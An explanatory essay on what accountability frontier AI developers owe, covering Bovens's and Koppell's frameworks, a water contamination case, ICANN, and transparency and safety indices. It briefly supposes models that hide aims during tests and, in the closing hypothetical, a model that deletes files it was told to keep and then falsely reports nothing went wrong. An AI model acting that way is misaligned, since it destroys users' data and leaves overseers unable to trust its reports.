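# The forms of accountability AI developers owe, and what audits, incident reports and laws measure

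## Two meanings of accountability and its five dimensions

Accountability, in its most common sense, is the obligation of a person or organisation to answer to somebody else for its conduct. Elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify themselves before a public assembly ten times a year, and those who failed to win its confidence could face a jury trial, exile or death. People now make the same demand of private companies, including frontier AI developers. These are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train or greatly extend AI systems with capabilities at or near the best available. Some critics want such a company to publish its test results, some want it to pay for the harm it causes, and others want a regulator who can order it to stop.

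Scholars have never agreed on what "accountability" means. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions. Legislators also use the word loosely. Between 2001 and 2006, members of the US Congress put it in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in every two-year term, but most of those bills hardly used it again and did not define it.

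### A quality and a relation

The count of bills comes from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, as cited in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens 2010). In that paper, Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht, argued that much of the confusion comes from using one word for two concepts.

Bovens distinguishes two concepts of accountability. The first, which he calls a virtue, is the quality of an organisation that behaves openly and fairly and takes its duties seriously. The second, which he calls a mechanism, is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum and may face consequences. A forum is a person or body that can question the actor and pass judgement, such as a court, a regulator, a board or the public.

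An organisation can have either the quality or the relation without the other. A company with scrupulous staff and no outside supervisor may behave very well while answering to nobody, and a closely supervised company may still behave badly. The remedies also differ, since bad conduct calls for better conduct and a missing or powerless forum calls for a new institution. Bovens illustrates the confusion with a dispute between two political scientists that began in the 1930s. Herman Finer insisted on arrangements for correcting and punishing officials, up to dismissal, while Carl Friedrich trusted the officials' own sense of responsibility and their professional standards. They were partly arguing about different things, and Bovens thinks each had a point, since a forum needs standards to judge by and standards mean little if nobody can enforce them.

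The relation has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, what resulted and what procedures it followed. After a failure, it usually also has to give an explanation. Then the forum asks questions and may challenge the information or the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars dispute whether that last part is essential. Bovens holds that it is, because the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, separates being held to account from providing information as a courtesy. He prefers the word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without being able to impose formal penalties, and because forums sometimes reward conduct they approve of. Bad publicity also counts as a consequence.

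A forum can call an actor to account without being its principal, the party that delegated the task. Parliament is both principal and forum to a minister, but a court is only a forum to the companies that appear before it, since it delegated nothing to them. This matters for private developers because people other than their investors and customers also have a claim to an explanation. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) applies Bovens's relation to AI. In its account, developers are among the actors and have to explain such things as the data they used and the malfunctions they foresee, and the forum may be a court, a supervisor or an auditor.

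### Five questions about an organisation

Identifying who answers to whom does not establish what the forum expects. In *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005), Jonathan Koppell, then at the Yale School of Management, observed that some scholars used "accountable" to mean under control, while others meant transparent, law-abiding or responsive to popular demand. He distinguished five dimensions of accountability, which he used in a case study of ICANN, the organisation that administers the internet's address directory, and to argue that conflicting expectations of accountability make organisations less effective.

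Each dimension below has a test question, which follows the version in *Public accountability* (Zumofen, 2016). The last column adapts each dimension to AI companies.

| Dimension | Test question | What it means for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Did the organisation reveal the facts of its performance? | It reveals the facts of its conduct and performance. |
| Liability | Did it face consequences for its performance? | It pays a price for its conduct, whether in damages, fines or lost business. |
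| Controllability | Did it do what its principal wanted? | Someone with authority over it can make it do, change or stop something. |
| Responsibility | Did it follow the rules? | It keeps to the law, professional standards and its own published policies. |
| Responsiveness | Did it meet the demand or need? | It meets the needs and demands of the people it affects. |

Several of these words are easily confused with their other meanings. Liability here is broader than legal liability, because a boycott counts as a consequence. Controllability refers to power over the company, not the developer's ability to make its AI system behave as intended. A company could have complete control of its models without any outsider having control of the company. Responsibility here means following rules, though in ordinary speech it can also mean causing something, deserving blame for it, or having the job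 of preventing it.

Responsiveness can mean meeting people's demands or meeting their needs, and an organisation can do one while neglecting the other. As Cranefield and Oren explain Koppell's terms, demands are the preferences people express when an organisation polls or consults them, and needs are the goals it ought to pursue on their behalf.

### One contamination, five answers

A case from outside AI shows how much the five answers can differ. In May 2024 *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea and fever, got into the tap water around Brixham in Devon, England. The supplier, South West Water, told more than 16,000 households and businesses to boil their water, some of them for 54 days. The court later heard of 537 probable or confirmed cases of illness and at least ten hospital admissions, according to LBC's *South West Water gets record £1.93m fine for drinking water contamination*.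 Investigators from the regulator, the Drinking Water Inspectorate, concluded that the parasite had probably entered through a faulty air valve on farmland, according to its *South West Water fined a record £1.853 million for drinking water failures* (2026).

The company's record on transparency is mixed. It notified the Inspectorate of the incident but informed its customers less well. Hello Rayo's *South West Water increases compensation after cryptosporidium outbreak* (2024) noted that the company had said the water was safe before its own sampling found the parasite. The data it reviewed after the first alert had shown no problem, so the reassurance may have been an honest mistake, but residents told the court about conflicting messages.

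Liability looks stronger. South West Water pleaded guilty and was fined £1,853,000, a record for a drinking water offence, and its owner, Pennon, says the outbreak cost nearly £40 million in total. The company also admitted liability in a civil claim by residents who fell ill. It is unclear whether the right people paid. Tavistock Today's *'A serious failure'* reports that the local member of parliament called the fine small and that some residents feared they would pay it through their water bills.

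Before the outbreak, the company did worst on controllability, if the regulator counts as the principal. In 2020 the Inspectorate had made what the judge called a "clear recommendation" about maintaining air valves. The company drafted a policy of regular inspections but never put it into practice. Tavistock Today's *South West Water fined under £2m for supplying unfit drinking water* reported the company's defence that these measures were recommendations and not mandatory. That is a fair reply to the charge of breaking a rule, but it comes close to admitting that the regulator could not get the company to do anything. After the outbreak the Inspectorate issued a formal legal notice requiring improvements, which is harder to ignore.

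Whether the company met its responsibility depends on the kind of rule. It broke the law, since supplying water unfit for human consumption is a criminal offence in England. There was no established industry standard for it to break, and the judge took that into account in placing its culpability at the lower end of the high category. The company had a written inspection policy but did not carry it out.

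As for responsiveness, the company first offered affected households £15, added £100 after criticism, and then raised the standard payment to £265 for customers who were still boiling their water. *‘Second class citizens’ blast at SWW over water bug* (Henderson, 2024) reported that councillors were still angry about the treatment of the village of Kingswear. Beyond these demands, customers needed clean water, which the company failed to supply for weeks. It then protected the supply with permanent ultraviolet treatment and fine filtration at the two reservoirs that serve the area.

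The answers cannot be inferred from one another. Investigators also found unlawful connections between a farm's private borehole and the public mains, a second possible source of the parasite. If the contamination came through those connections, the company could have inspected every valve, as the regulator wished, and people would still have fallen ill.

### Other ways to divide the subject

Koppell was partly reacting to an older scheme, associated with the public administration scholar Barbara Romzek, that sorts accountability into hierarchical, legal, professional and political types. *Multiple Accountability Relationships Matrix* (Bergsteiner and Avery, 2006) quotes his complaint that the scheme mixes things that differ in substance, and gives the example of a lawyer in a politicised, hierarchical government department, who fits all four types at once. Koppell's own dimensions overlap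 too, since a company that defies a lawful order fails on both controllability and responsibility. But this is less of a problem than not knowing which type a case belongs to, because controllability and responsibility are still separate questions.

Recent work on AI mostly analyses the parts of an accountability relation instead of classifying the demands. In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi define accountability as answerability, which exists only where the parties recognise an authority, the authority can interrogate the agent, and the arrangement limits the agent's power. They describe the relation by seven features, including the agent, the forum, the standards and the consequences, and list four goals that policymakers pursue through it: compliance, report, oversight and enforcement. Compliance is close to Koppell's responsibility, report to transparency,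 and enforcement to liability, but there is no separate goal for responsiveness.

Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) took a broader approach in *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability*. They searched five databases, narrowed 880 articles to 67, and coded the text into 13 dimensions under six themes: what triggers the process, which entity must answer, in what situation, to which forum, by what criteria, and under what sanctions. This is a good checklist for describing a particular case, such as who should answer when a hospital's diagnostic software fails, but it is less useful for comparing what different critics want from the same company.

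Koppell's five dimensions are workable for that purpose. They match complaints that people make, and each draws on different evidence: transparency on a company's disclosures, liability on penalties and losses, controllability on what happens to orders and requests, responsibility on rulebooks, and responsiveness on the experience of affected people. None of the five identifies the forum, so each has to be paired with Bovens's question of who is asking and with what power.

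Zumofen objects that the scheme ignores context and relies on the relation between a principal and its agent, although organisations now answer to many parties that delegated nothing to them. Zumofen also separates accountability from control, because control can operate before or during an action whereas accountability comes afterwards. On that view, controllability belongs under another heading. The terminological point is reasonable, but dropping the dimension would be a serious loss where harm may be hard to reverse, because a forum that can only ask questions afterwards cannot prevent that harm.

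Bovens's more basic objection is that accountability as a quality, where he places Koppell's dimensions, is an "essentially contested" concept. People disagree about what accountable behaviour is, and their standards vary with the role, the institution, the period and the politics of whoever is judging. Transparency, responsibility and responsiveness are themselves umbrella terms, which a researcher has to turn into specific indicators before measuring anything. The resulting measures often do not share a scale. For example, a £1.85 million fine and a week of muddled advice about tap water have no common unit.

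Accountability can still be measured one dimension at a time. Bovens praises the Global Accountability Framework of One World Trust, a charity that rated 30 large organisations a year on transparency, participation, evaluation and the handling of complaints. For transparency, its researchers checked, among other things, whether an organisation answered every information request within a set time and gave reasons for refusals. Other researchers could have chosen different indicators, so a score on one dimension can be interpreted only alongside its indicators. A single accountability score for a company would also hide judgements about what matters more.

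### Where the evidence about AI developers comes from

Much of the evidence about AI developers comes from four sources. A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Because the developer writes it, it belongs to the informing stage in Bovens's terms. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The framework adds to the rules that the company can keep or break.

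In an *audit*, someone independent of the work examines a developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria. Auditors' access varies widely. An *incident report* records an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or escaped its intended limits. Legal definitions of an incident are often narrower. Nguyen and colleagues class audits and reports as "facilitators" of accountability and don't include them in their 13 dimensions. The Brixham valves illustrate why, since the regulator had given its advice in 2020, four years before anyone fell ill.

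## Why private AI developers owe an account, and to whom

The five dimensions were drawn up for organisations with public tasks, and a private company may not owe anyone as much. Unlike South West Water, which supplies a necessity to households that cannot choose another supplier, a frontier AI developer competes for customers, and nobody appointed it to do anything. Its defenders can argue that it owes nothing beyond obeying the law, keeping its contracts and making money for its investors.

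*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes two common views of who may demand an account from the powerful: those who entrusted them with power (delegation), or the people their decisions affect (participation). The World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it, but its critics want it to answer to the poor people who live with its policies. Multinational companies did not get their power through such delegation, so anyone who bases accountability on delegation alone will overlook them.

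The case for an account from AI developers therefore has to start from the people they affect:

1. Those who exercise large power over others without their consent owe them an account.
2. Frontier AI developers exercise large power over others without their consent.
3. So frontier AI developers owe those people an account.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but people dispute both.

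### Does power without consent create a duty to answer?

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Such power restricts their freedom and places some people above others. Rules on its use, and a way to challenge and ultimately replace those who break them, restore some equality by giving those people power over the powerful. Lazar argues that using power wisely is not enough, because the subjects of a benevolent dictator still depend on the dictator's goodwill. People must also be able to find out whether the powerful are following the rules, since they cannot challenge a breach they don't know about.

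This premise may be too broad. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected by a decision gave people a right to take part in it, everyone who buys petrol could join the deliberations of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. But a right to an account is much weaker than a right to take part. A central bank can publish its reasons and answer a parliamentary committee's questions without giving every borrower a vote. The premise also covers only large, one-way power. "Large" has no exact boundary, so the premise cannot settle some marginal cases.

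People can owe an account even without a relationship, such as employment, that creates the duty. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) draws on a distinction by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. An employee answers to an employer under a contract, but a noisy neighbour has to answer to the people next door without one, because ordinary standards of decency apply to everyone. On its own, this supports a narrower duty than Lazar's argument does, since the neighbour answers for noise already made. It would justify making a developer answer for harm it had caused, but it is a weaker basis for demanding test results before a release, unless creating the risk is itself a wrong, as when the neighbour stores explosives in the garage.

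### Do AI developers have that kind of power?

Lazar's example is COMPAS, software that informs decisions in the United States about whether to detain defendants before trial. In the past, an individual could influence such decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, which owns COMPAS, could do so by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. A frontier developer has similar power on a larger scale, since one change in training can alter the answers that every user of a model receives. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes such private power as public authority in practice, without the usual public authorisation.

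Lazar argues that a company with modest effects on enough people has significant power, even if any single answer from its model may matter little. A user can ignore a chatbot's advice, and a bank that uses a model to assess loans has chosen to rely on it. Lazar's claim is plausible for opinions and habits, though effects on these are harder to demonstrate than an effect on bail decisions. The developer also shares this power with the businesses that deploy its models.

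Accidents and misuse provide a clearer case, because they can hurt people who have never used the product. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts, who assigned primary responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. According to the study, vulnerable people have little recourse without mandatory standards, enforcement and liability. These judgements support the claim that developers make the choices while other people bear much of the harm, though they do not establish how large the risks are.

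### Users who consent and can leave

Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that neither market pressure nor the law is strong enough to make today's AI products reliably accountable. Market pressure does work for some products. Companies submit wireless equipment for testing, for example, because customers would not buy a hotspot that works with only some of their devices. One likely reason it works less well for AI is that a buyer soon notices a hotspot that fails to connect, but cannot easily tell that a model gives worse advice to some groups of people or would help an attacker. A developer's power over its users may therefore be less consensual than it looks, even though they accept terms of service and can switch to a competitor.

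Consent also depends on information, so it cannot replace the account. A user who does not know what the company found in its tests has not meaningfully agreed to the risk. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that the public needs a way to raise problems collectively once a system is in use, because the consent of the governed includes the ability to withdraw it. Cancelling a subscription is not enough to withdraw consent, because it gives the customer no say in what the company does next and is not an option for people who never used the product.

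The objection is still partly right. An adult who pays for a writing assistant, understands its faults and could easily switch to another has roughly the same claim on the developer as on the maker of a word processor. The case for a larger duty rests mainly on people who cannot opt out of a model's effects, such as a loan applicant whose bank uses the model or a hospital patient whose records are stolen by an attacker using it.

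### Owners, courts and governments

Perhaps existing institutions already hold private AI developers to account. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *ICANN Inc*, private corporations answer for their conduct to their members or shareholders, to customers who can go to a competitor, and to courts or regulators.

Shareholders have a claim to an account, but they entrusted the company only with money. They could not give it a right over strangers, because they had no such right themselves. Their interests also differ from other people's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer that slows down for safety is put at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society at large. According to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), Anthropic removed a central commitment from its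 safety policy in February 2026, and its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

A company that pays for all the harm it causes may still owe an explanation. To get compensation, an injured person first has to establish what caused the harm, which may require the developer's own records. Compensation fails when the damage exceeds the company's assets, or when each person's loss is too small for anyone to sue. In Lazar's view, paying afterwards is also inadequate because it leaves the company's power in place. For example, a landlord who enters tenants' homes whenever he likes wrongs them even if he pays for what he breaks.

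A more political objection is that governments, not firms, answer to the public. Elected officials make the rules, companies follow them, and voters remove officials who regulate badly. A company that dealt with the public directly might claim a mandate that nobody gave it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes the related argument that publishing the principles a company writes for its own models does not make the company accountable to the people those principles govern, and that only democratic authorisation can make the principles legitimate.

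This is persuasive about who should make the rules. But a government cannot regulate a company without knowing what it is doing, so even on this view the company owes the government an account. Scholars disagree about how well the rest of the chain works. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to keep private AI power in check, given how little they have done about economic inequality. That goes too far, because a government that has done little about inequality can still ban a product and, as Kun notes, car makers cannot refuse vehicle inspections.

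National borders are a more serious problem. A model built in California can harm people in Kenya, who have no vote in American elections. Grant and Keohane find no global public that could replace voters, and warn that accountability to citizens at home can work against people abroad. Governments also abuse their powers over technology companies. The Just Security essay criticises Gabon's suspension of Facebook and TikTok and the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

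A modest version of the argument holds. Governments should have the leading role, but anyone exposed to a serious risk without agreeing to it has a claim to an account, which somebody else may have to demand on their behalf. The argument does not show that a developer gains a right to its power by explaining itself. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that companies can adopt fair procedures and still hold authority that does not come from the consent of the governed.

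### Who can demand what

A claim to an account is not automatically a claim to all five dimensions. How far it extends depends on its ground.

| Forum | Ground of the claim | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They rely on a product whose workings they cannot inspect. | Transparency about its limits, liability for defects, responsiveness to complaints |
| Injured third parties | They suffered harm from a risk they never accepted. | Liability, and enough transparency to establish the cause |
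| Shareholders | They entrusted the company with their money. | Controllability through votes and the board, transparency about finances and major risks |
| Employees | They do the work and may share the blame for it. | Responsibility, and responsiveness to the concerns they raise |
| Governments | Citizens gave them authority to make and enforce the law. | Transparency, controllability, responsibility, and liability through fines |
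| The public at large | It bears risks that it did not authorise. | Transparency, and responsiveness to its needs |

Only shareholders and governments can demand controllability, because it requires authority over the company. Users can instruct a model, but that gives them no control over its developer.

AI developers also owe an account to their employees, even though employees normally answer to their employer. Employees often see a failure before any outsider does, and they share the blame if they help to hide it. They are therefore entitled to insist that the company follow the law and its own safety policies, though not to run it.

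The public has the broadest claim to an account but the weakest means of pressing it, so somebody has to act on its behalf. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, writing in Just Security, wants AI companies to set up independent bodies with binding powers. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Its rulings on individual cases bind the company, but its recommendations do not, and Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds it. Meta can restore a video it wrongly took down, but a developer may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous model. The essay does not discuss this limitation of using the board as a template for AI.

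### Multiple accountabilities disorder

Forums with good claims can make incompatible demands, and Lechterman notes that it is often unclear which claim should come first. These conflicts can make an organization less effective, a problem Koppell called "multiple accountabilities disorder". Its leaders may try to please every forum and settle on a compromise that satisfies none of them.

Koppell's case was ICANN, a private non-profit corporation in California. The Clinton administration decided in 1997 to privatise the management of internet domain names, and ICANN took on the task in 1998 under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce (Internet Governance Project, *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency*, 2022). ICANN administers the root, the single top level of the naming system on which all domain names depend. Weber and Gunnarson, in *A Constitutional Solution for Internet Governance*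 (2012), explain that no computer on the internet can find a name that ICANN has rejected or removed. They consider this power as coercive as a government's power over broadcasting licences.

Different groups expected different things from ICANN. The Department of Commerce held ICANN's contract and could insist on changes, which is a demand for controllability. Internet users wanted representation, a form of responsiveness. Some governments wanted to hand the whole task to an intergovernmental body.

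ICANN first tried to meet the demand for representation by letting internet users around the world elect five members of its board in 2000. Palfrey's *The End of the Experiment* (2004) judged this experiment in global democracy a failure. But in a February 2002 announcement archived by the mailing list Politech (2002), ICANN's chairman, Vint Cerf, said that ICANN had to act quickly and reject practices that "emphasized process over achievement". ICANN phased out the five seats. CircleID's *A Closed and Secret Process is Not the Answer to Reform* objected that ICANN had abolished the structure meant to represent users and offered nothing in its place. Meanwhile, the Department of Commerce extended ICANN's contract by a year and told it that its reforms had to succeed.

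These demands did conflict, but ICANN's main problem may have been that too little constrained its board. Weber and Gunnarson reach nearly the opposite diagnosis from the first, that no mechanism bound the board to stay within its authority and keep its commitments. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller noted that ICANN typically responded to complaints about its accountability by creating more opportunities for public comment and review. The Technology Policy Institute (2014) said that ICANN's leaders could change most of its accountability procedures without external constraint. More recently, the board resolved to suspend an accountability safeguard in its bylaws, according to CircleID's *ICANN is Broken*. The two diagnoses are compatible, because ICANN had to choose among conflicting demands and weak constraints let it choose as it liked.

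An organisation can answer to several forums without facing conflicting expectations. *Conflictual Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the heads of government agencies in seven countries. Almost all answered to several important forums, but only about half thought that those forums had conflicting expectations. Where expectations conflicted, ministries tended to exert more control and agencies tended to cultivate outside supporters. Both also had more contact with others and gathered more information. Some scholars see a benefit in this, because an organisation that has to consider several points of view may decide more carefully. However, the survey covered public agencies, and it measured how officials behaved, not whether their decisions improved.

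### Conflicts for AI developers

Transparency can conflict with a developer's interest in avoiding liability. Suppose a company's tests show that its chatbot sometimes encourages people in a mental health crisis to harm themselves, and the company publishes the result but releases the model anyway. If a user later dies, the family's lawyers can use the publication as evidence that the company knew of the danger, while a rival that never ran the test can say it didn't know. Lawyers therefore have a reason to advise vague wording, and managers may prefer not to test at all. This incentive is limited because a court may also find against a company that failed to look for an obvious danger or to warn of it. The published result is damaging in this example mainly because the company released a model it knew to be dangerous, which is something liability is partly meant to deter.

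Kun also notes that disclosure for accountability may conflict with safety, privacy and the protection of intellectual property. A full report on a model's ability to help make a biological weapon might list the steps where it helped most and the prompts that got past its safeguards. Outside scientists would need those details to check the company's conclusions, but the same details would help someone trying to build the weapon. Secrecy is also convenient for the company, and readers of a censored report cannot tell whether material was removed because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

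One response is to rank the demands. The law already ranks some of them, since a court order overrides shareholders' wishes. A general ranking is more dangerous. Schillemans and colleagues cite Barbara Romzek and Melvin Dubnick's 1987 study of the space shuttle Challenger as a warning of what can happen when one kind of accountability takes priority over everything else. If security always came before openness, AI companies would have an excuse to withhold almost anything.

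Dividing the demands among forums works better when the conflict is about information. A government body or an auditor with security clearance could read the full weapons report, while the public received the conclusions and a statement of what the reviewers had examined. The public would have to trust the reviewers, so their independence from the company would matter a great deal. Lawsuits call for a different division. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's findings on the probable cause of a crash out of suits for damages, but both sides can use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI could encourage candour without depriving injured people of evidence, provided it did not cover the company's own records.

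Separate channels do not help when the forums want opposite actions. If shareholders want a model released this month and the people exposed to its risks want it held back, the company cannot satisfy both. It is likely to side with whoever can penalize it more, and most of the people at risk have almost no way to penalize it unless a government or a court takes up their claim.

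## Transparency: does the developer reveal what it does?

Before a government or court can take up a claim against a developer, it has to find out what the developer did. A developer is transparent to the extent that it reveals its conduct and performance. It can limit which facts it reveals and who sees them. For example, a company might publish its safety tests but show the sources of its training data only to a regulator.

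### Four activities with one name

Discussions of AI use the word "transparency" for at least four activities. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Each of these would reveal something different about the case:

- publishing documents, such as a system card that gives the model's error rate on medical questions
- explaining a decision, such as why the company released the model despite that error rate
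- letting outsiders verify a claim, for instance by giving researchers the test questions and enough access to repeat the test
- making the model's workings intelligible, by tracing the internal computation that led to the wrong dose

In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues compared how governments and professional bodies define transparency and related terms. They use "transparency" only for relevant information that an organisation provides without being asked, and they treat people's ability to understand it as a separate requirement. They also cite research showing that publishing source code often doesn't prove that an automated process is fair, and that there may be other ways to prove it.

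An account to a forum needs the first three activities. The forum has to know the facts and the company's reasons, and it needs some way to check them because the company is reporting on itself. It can usually do without the fourth. A drug company can account for a medicine whose mechanism nobody understands by presenting its trials, and an AI developer can likewise say what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead. The forum does need the fourth when a company makes claims about its model's inner workings. If the company says the model has no hidden aims, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence, since a model with hidden aims might behave well in tests too.

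### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on disclosure since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the newest edition, covers 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. A developer earns one point for testing the model's risks before release and publishing the results at release, and another for publishing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests.

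The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. They compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional score and could correct the record or disclose more, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

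The 2025 average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Five large developers have taken part in every edition:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of these five | 38 | 50 | 38 |
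| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the figures above fit its published average.)

The rise and fall partly reflect changes in method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to write their own reports, and companies used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. The researchers also replaced 55 indicators, reworked 36 and made several stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained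 for.

Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the size of its training data. Neither company repeated its disclosure in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, though it had published one for Llama 2.

Companies also publish documents much more often than the means to verify them. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only two released what outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a good result comes from memorised answers. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM made its risk tests repeatable.

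Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM estimated the total cost of one of its models at only $10 million, and a company at the frontier may have more to lose by revealing its methods.

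### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on safety more broadly. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to governance. The institute's staff collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

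Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every domain. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade.

| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
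| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta has risen from D to D+, while OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain some of these changes.

No company's information-sharing grade was lower than its overall grade, which suggests that the experts were more impressed by companies' disclosures than by their conduct. But the information-sharing grade also reflects a company's positions on AI regulation, whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could therefore lose marks for its policy positions even if it disclosed everything about its models.

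### What a good score establishes

A point in the transparency index means that a company disclosed something specific enough to satisfy the indicator. The disclosure may still be false or incomplete, or it may reveal bad practice. A company can earn the point for disclosing its risk thresholds even if those thresholds would let it release a model at almost any level of risk. It can also earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) explains that a system can perform well while its maker discloses little, or perform badly while its maker discloses a lot.

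The safety index tries to judge quality, but mostly from what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company that takes poor precautions from one that takes good precautions but says little about them. Outside evidence sometimes helps. Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but the experts marked the company down because Meta was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it.

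### From disclosure to accountability

People who campaign for disclosure usually want it to change how companies behave. The Future of Life Institute, for example, hopes that making safety practices visible and comparable will put reputational pressure on companies. The reasoning is that companies will behave better if they expect disclosure to expose their failings and lead people to penalise them or make them change. This can work only if a forum reads what the company discloses, understands it and can act on it.

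Even reading everything that developers disclose is difficult. Wan and colleagues were specialists who knew what to look for, and they still took weeks to compile reports on six companies. They also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources independently, and it found relevant information they had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company. A member of the public who wants to know whether a product is safe is unlikely to do better by hand.

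Even when a developer discloses a result, readers may not understand it. A system card may report that a model scored 70% on a test of hacking skills, but this means little to a legislator who does not know how hard the tasks were or what a criminal could do with a model at that level. Experts can explain such figures to others if the company has published enough about how it ran the test.

The power to act is probably the condition that most often fails. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, say that boards of outside observers could not change AI companies from within, so their members took their concerns to the public. Published safety policies have had a similar weakness. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain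 dangers. The institute's experts objected but had no power to enforce the pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative in place.

The three companies with the highest transparency scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these buyers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. They can also hire people to read the documents, and they can buy from another company. If this explanation is right, accountability also produces transparency, because companies disclose more to people who can already penalise them. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so the pattern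 is loose.

Williams and colleagues go further and argue that transparency cannot really take effect unless someone can hold an organisation to account for failing to provide it. That is too strong as a general rule, because some companies publish a good deal that nobody can force them to. But a company can withdraw what it discloses voluntarily, as OpenAI and Meta have done.

### A candid system card

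Suppose a developer finds that in 4% of long tasks, its new model deletes files it was told to keep and then reports that nothing went wrong. The company fully describes the fault in its system card and releases the model the same day. A hospital whose staff have not read the card uses the model to reorganise its archive and loses some patients' records.

The developer did well on transparency. It would earn the index's point for publishing its risk tests, because the indicator requires publication at release, not earlier. But publishing at release gave nobody outside the company a chance to object beforehand. The hospital could at least have read the warning in the card and kept backups, but its patients had no such chance, so the warning does not resolve their complaint.

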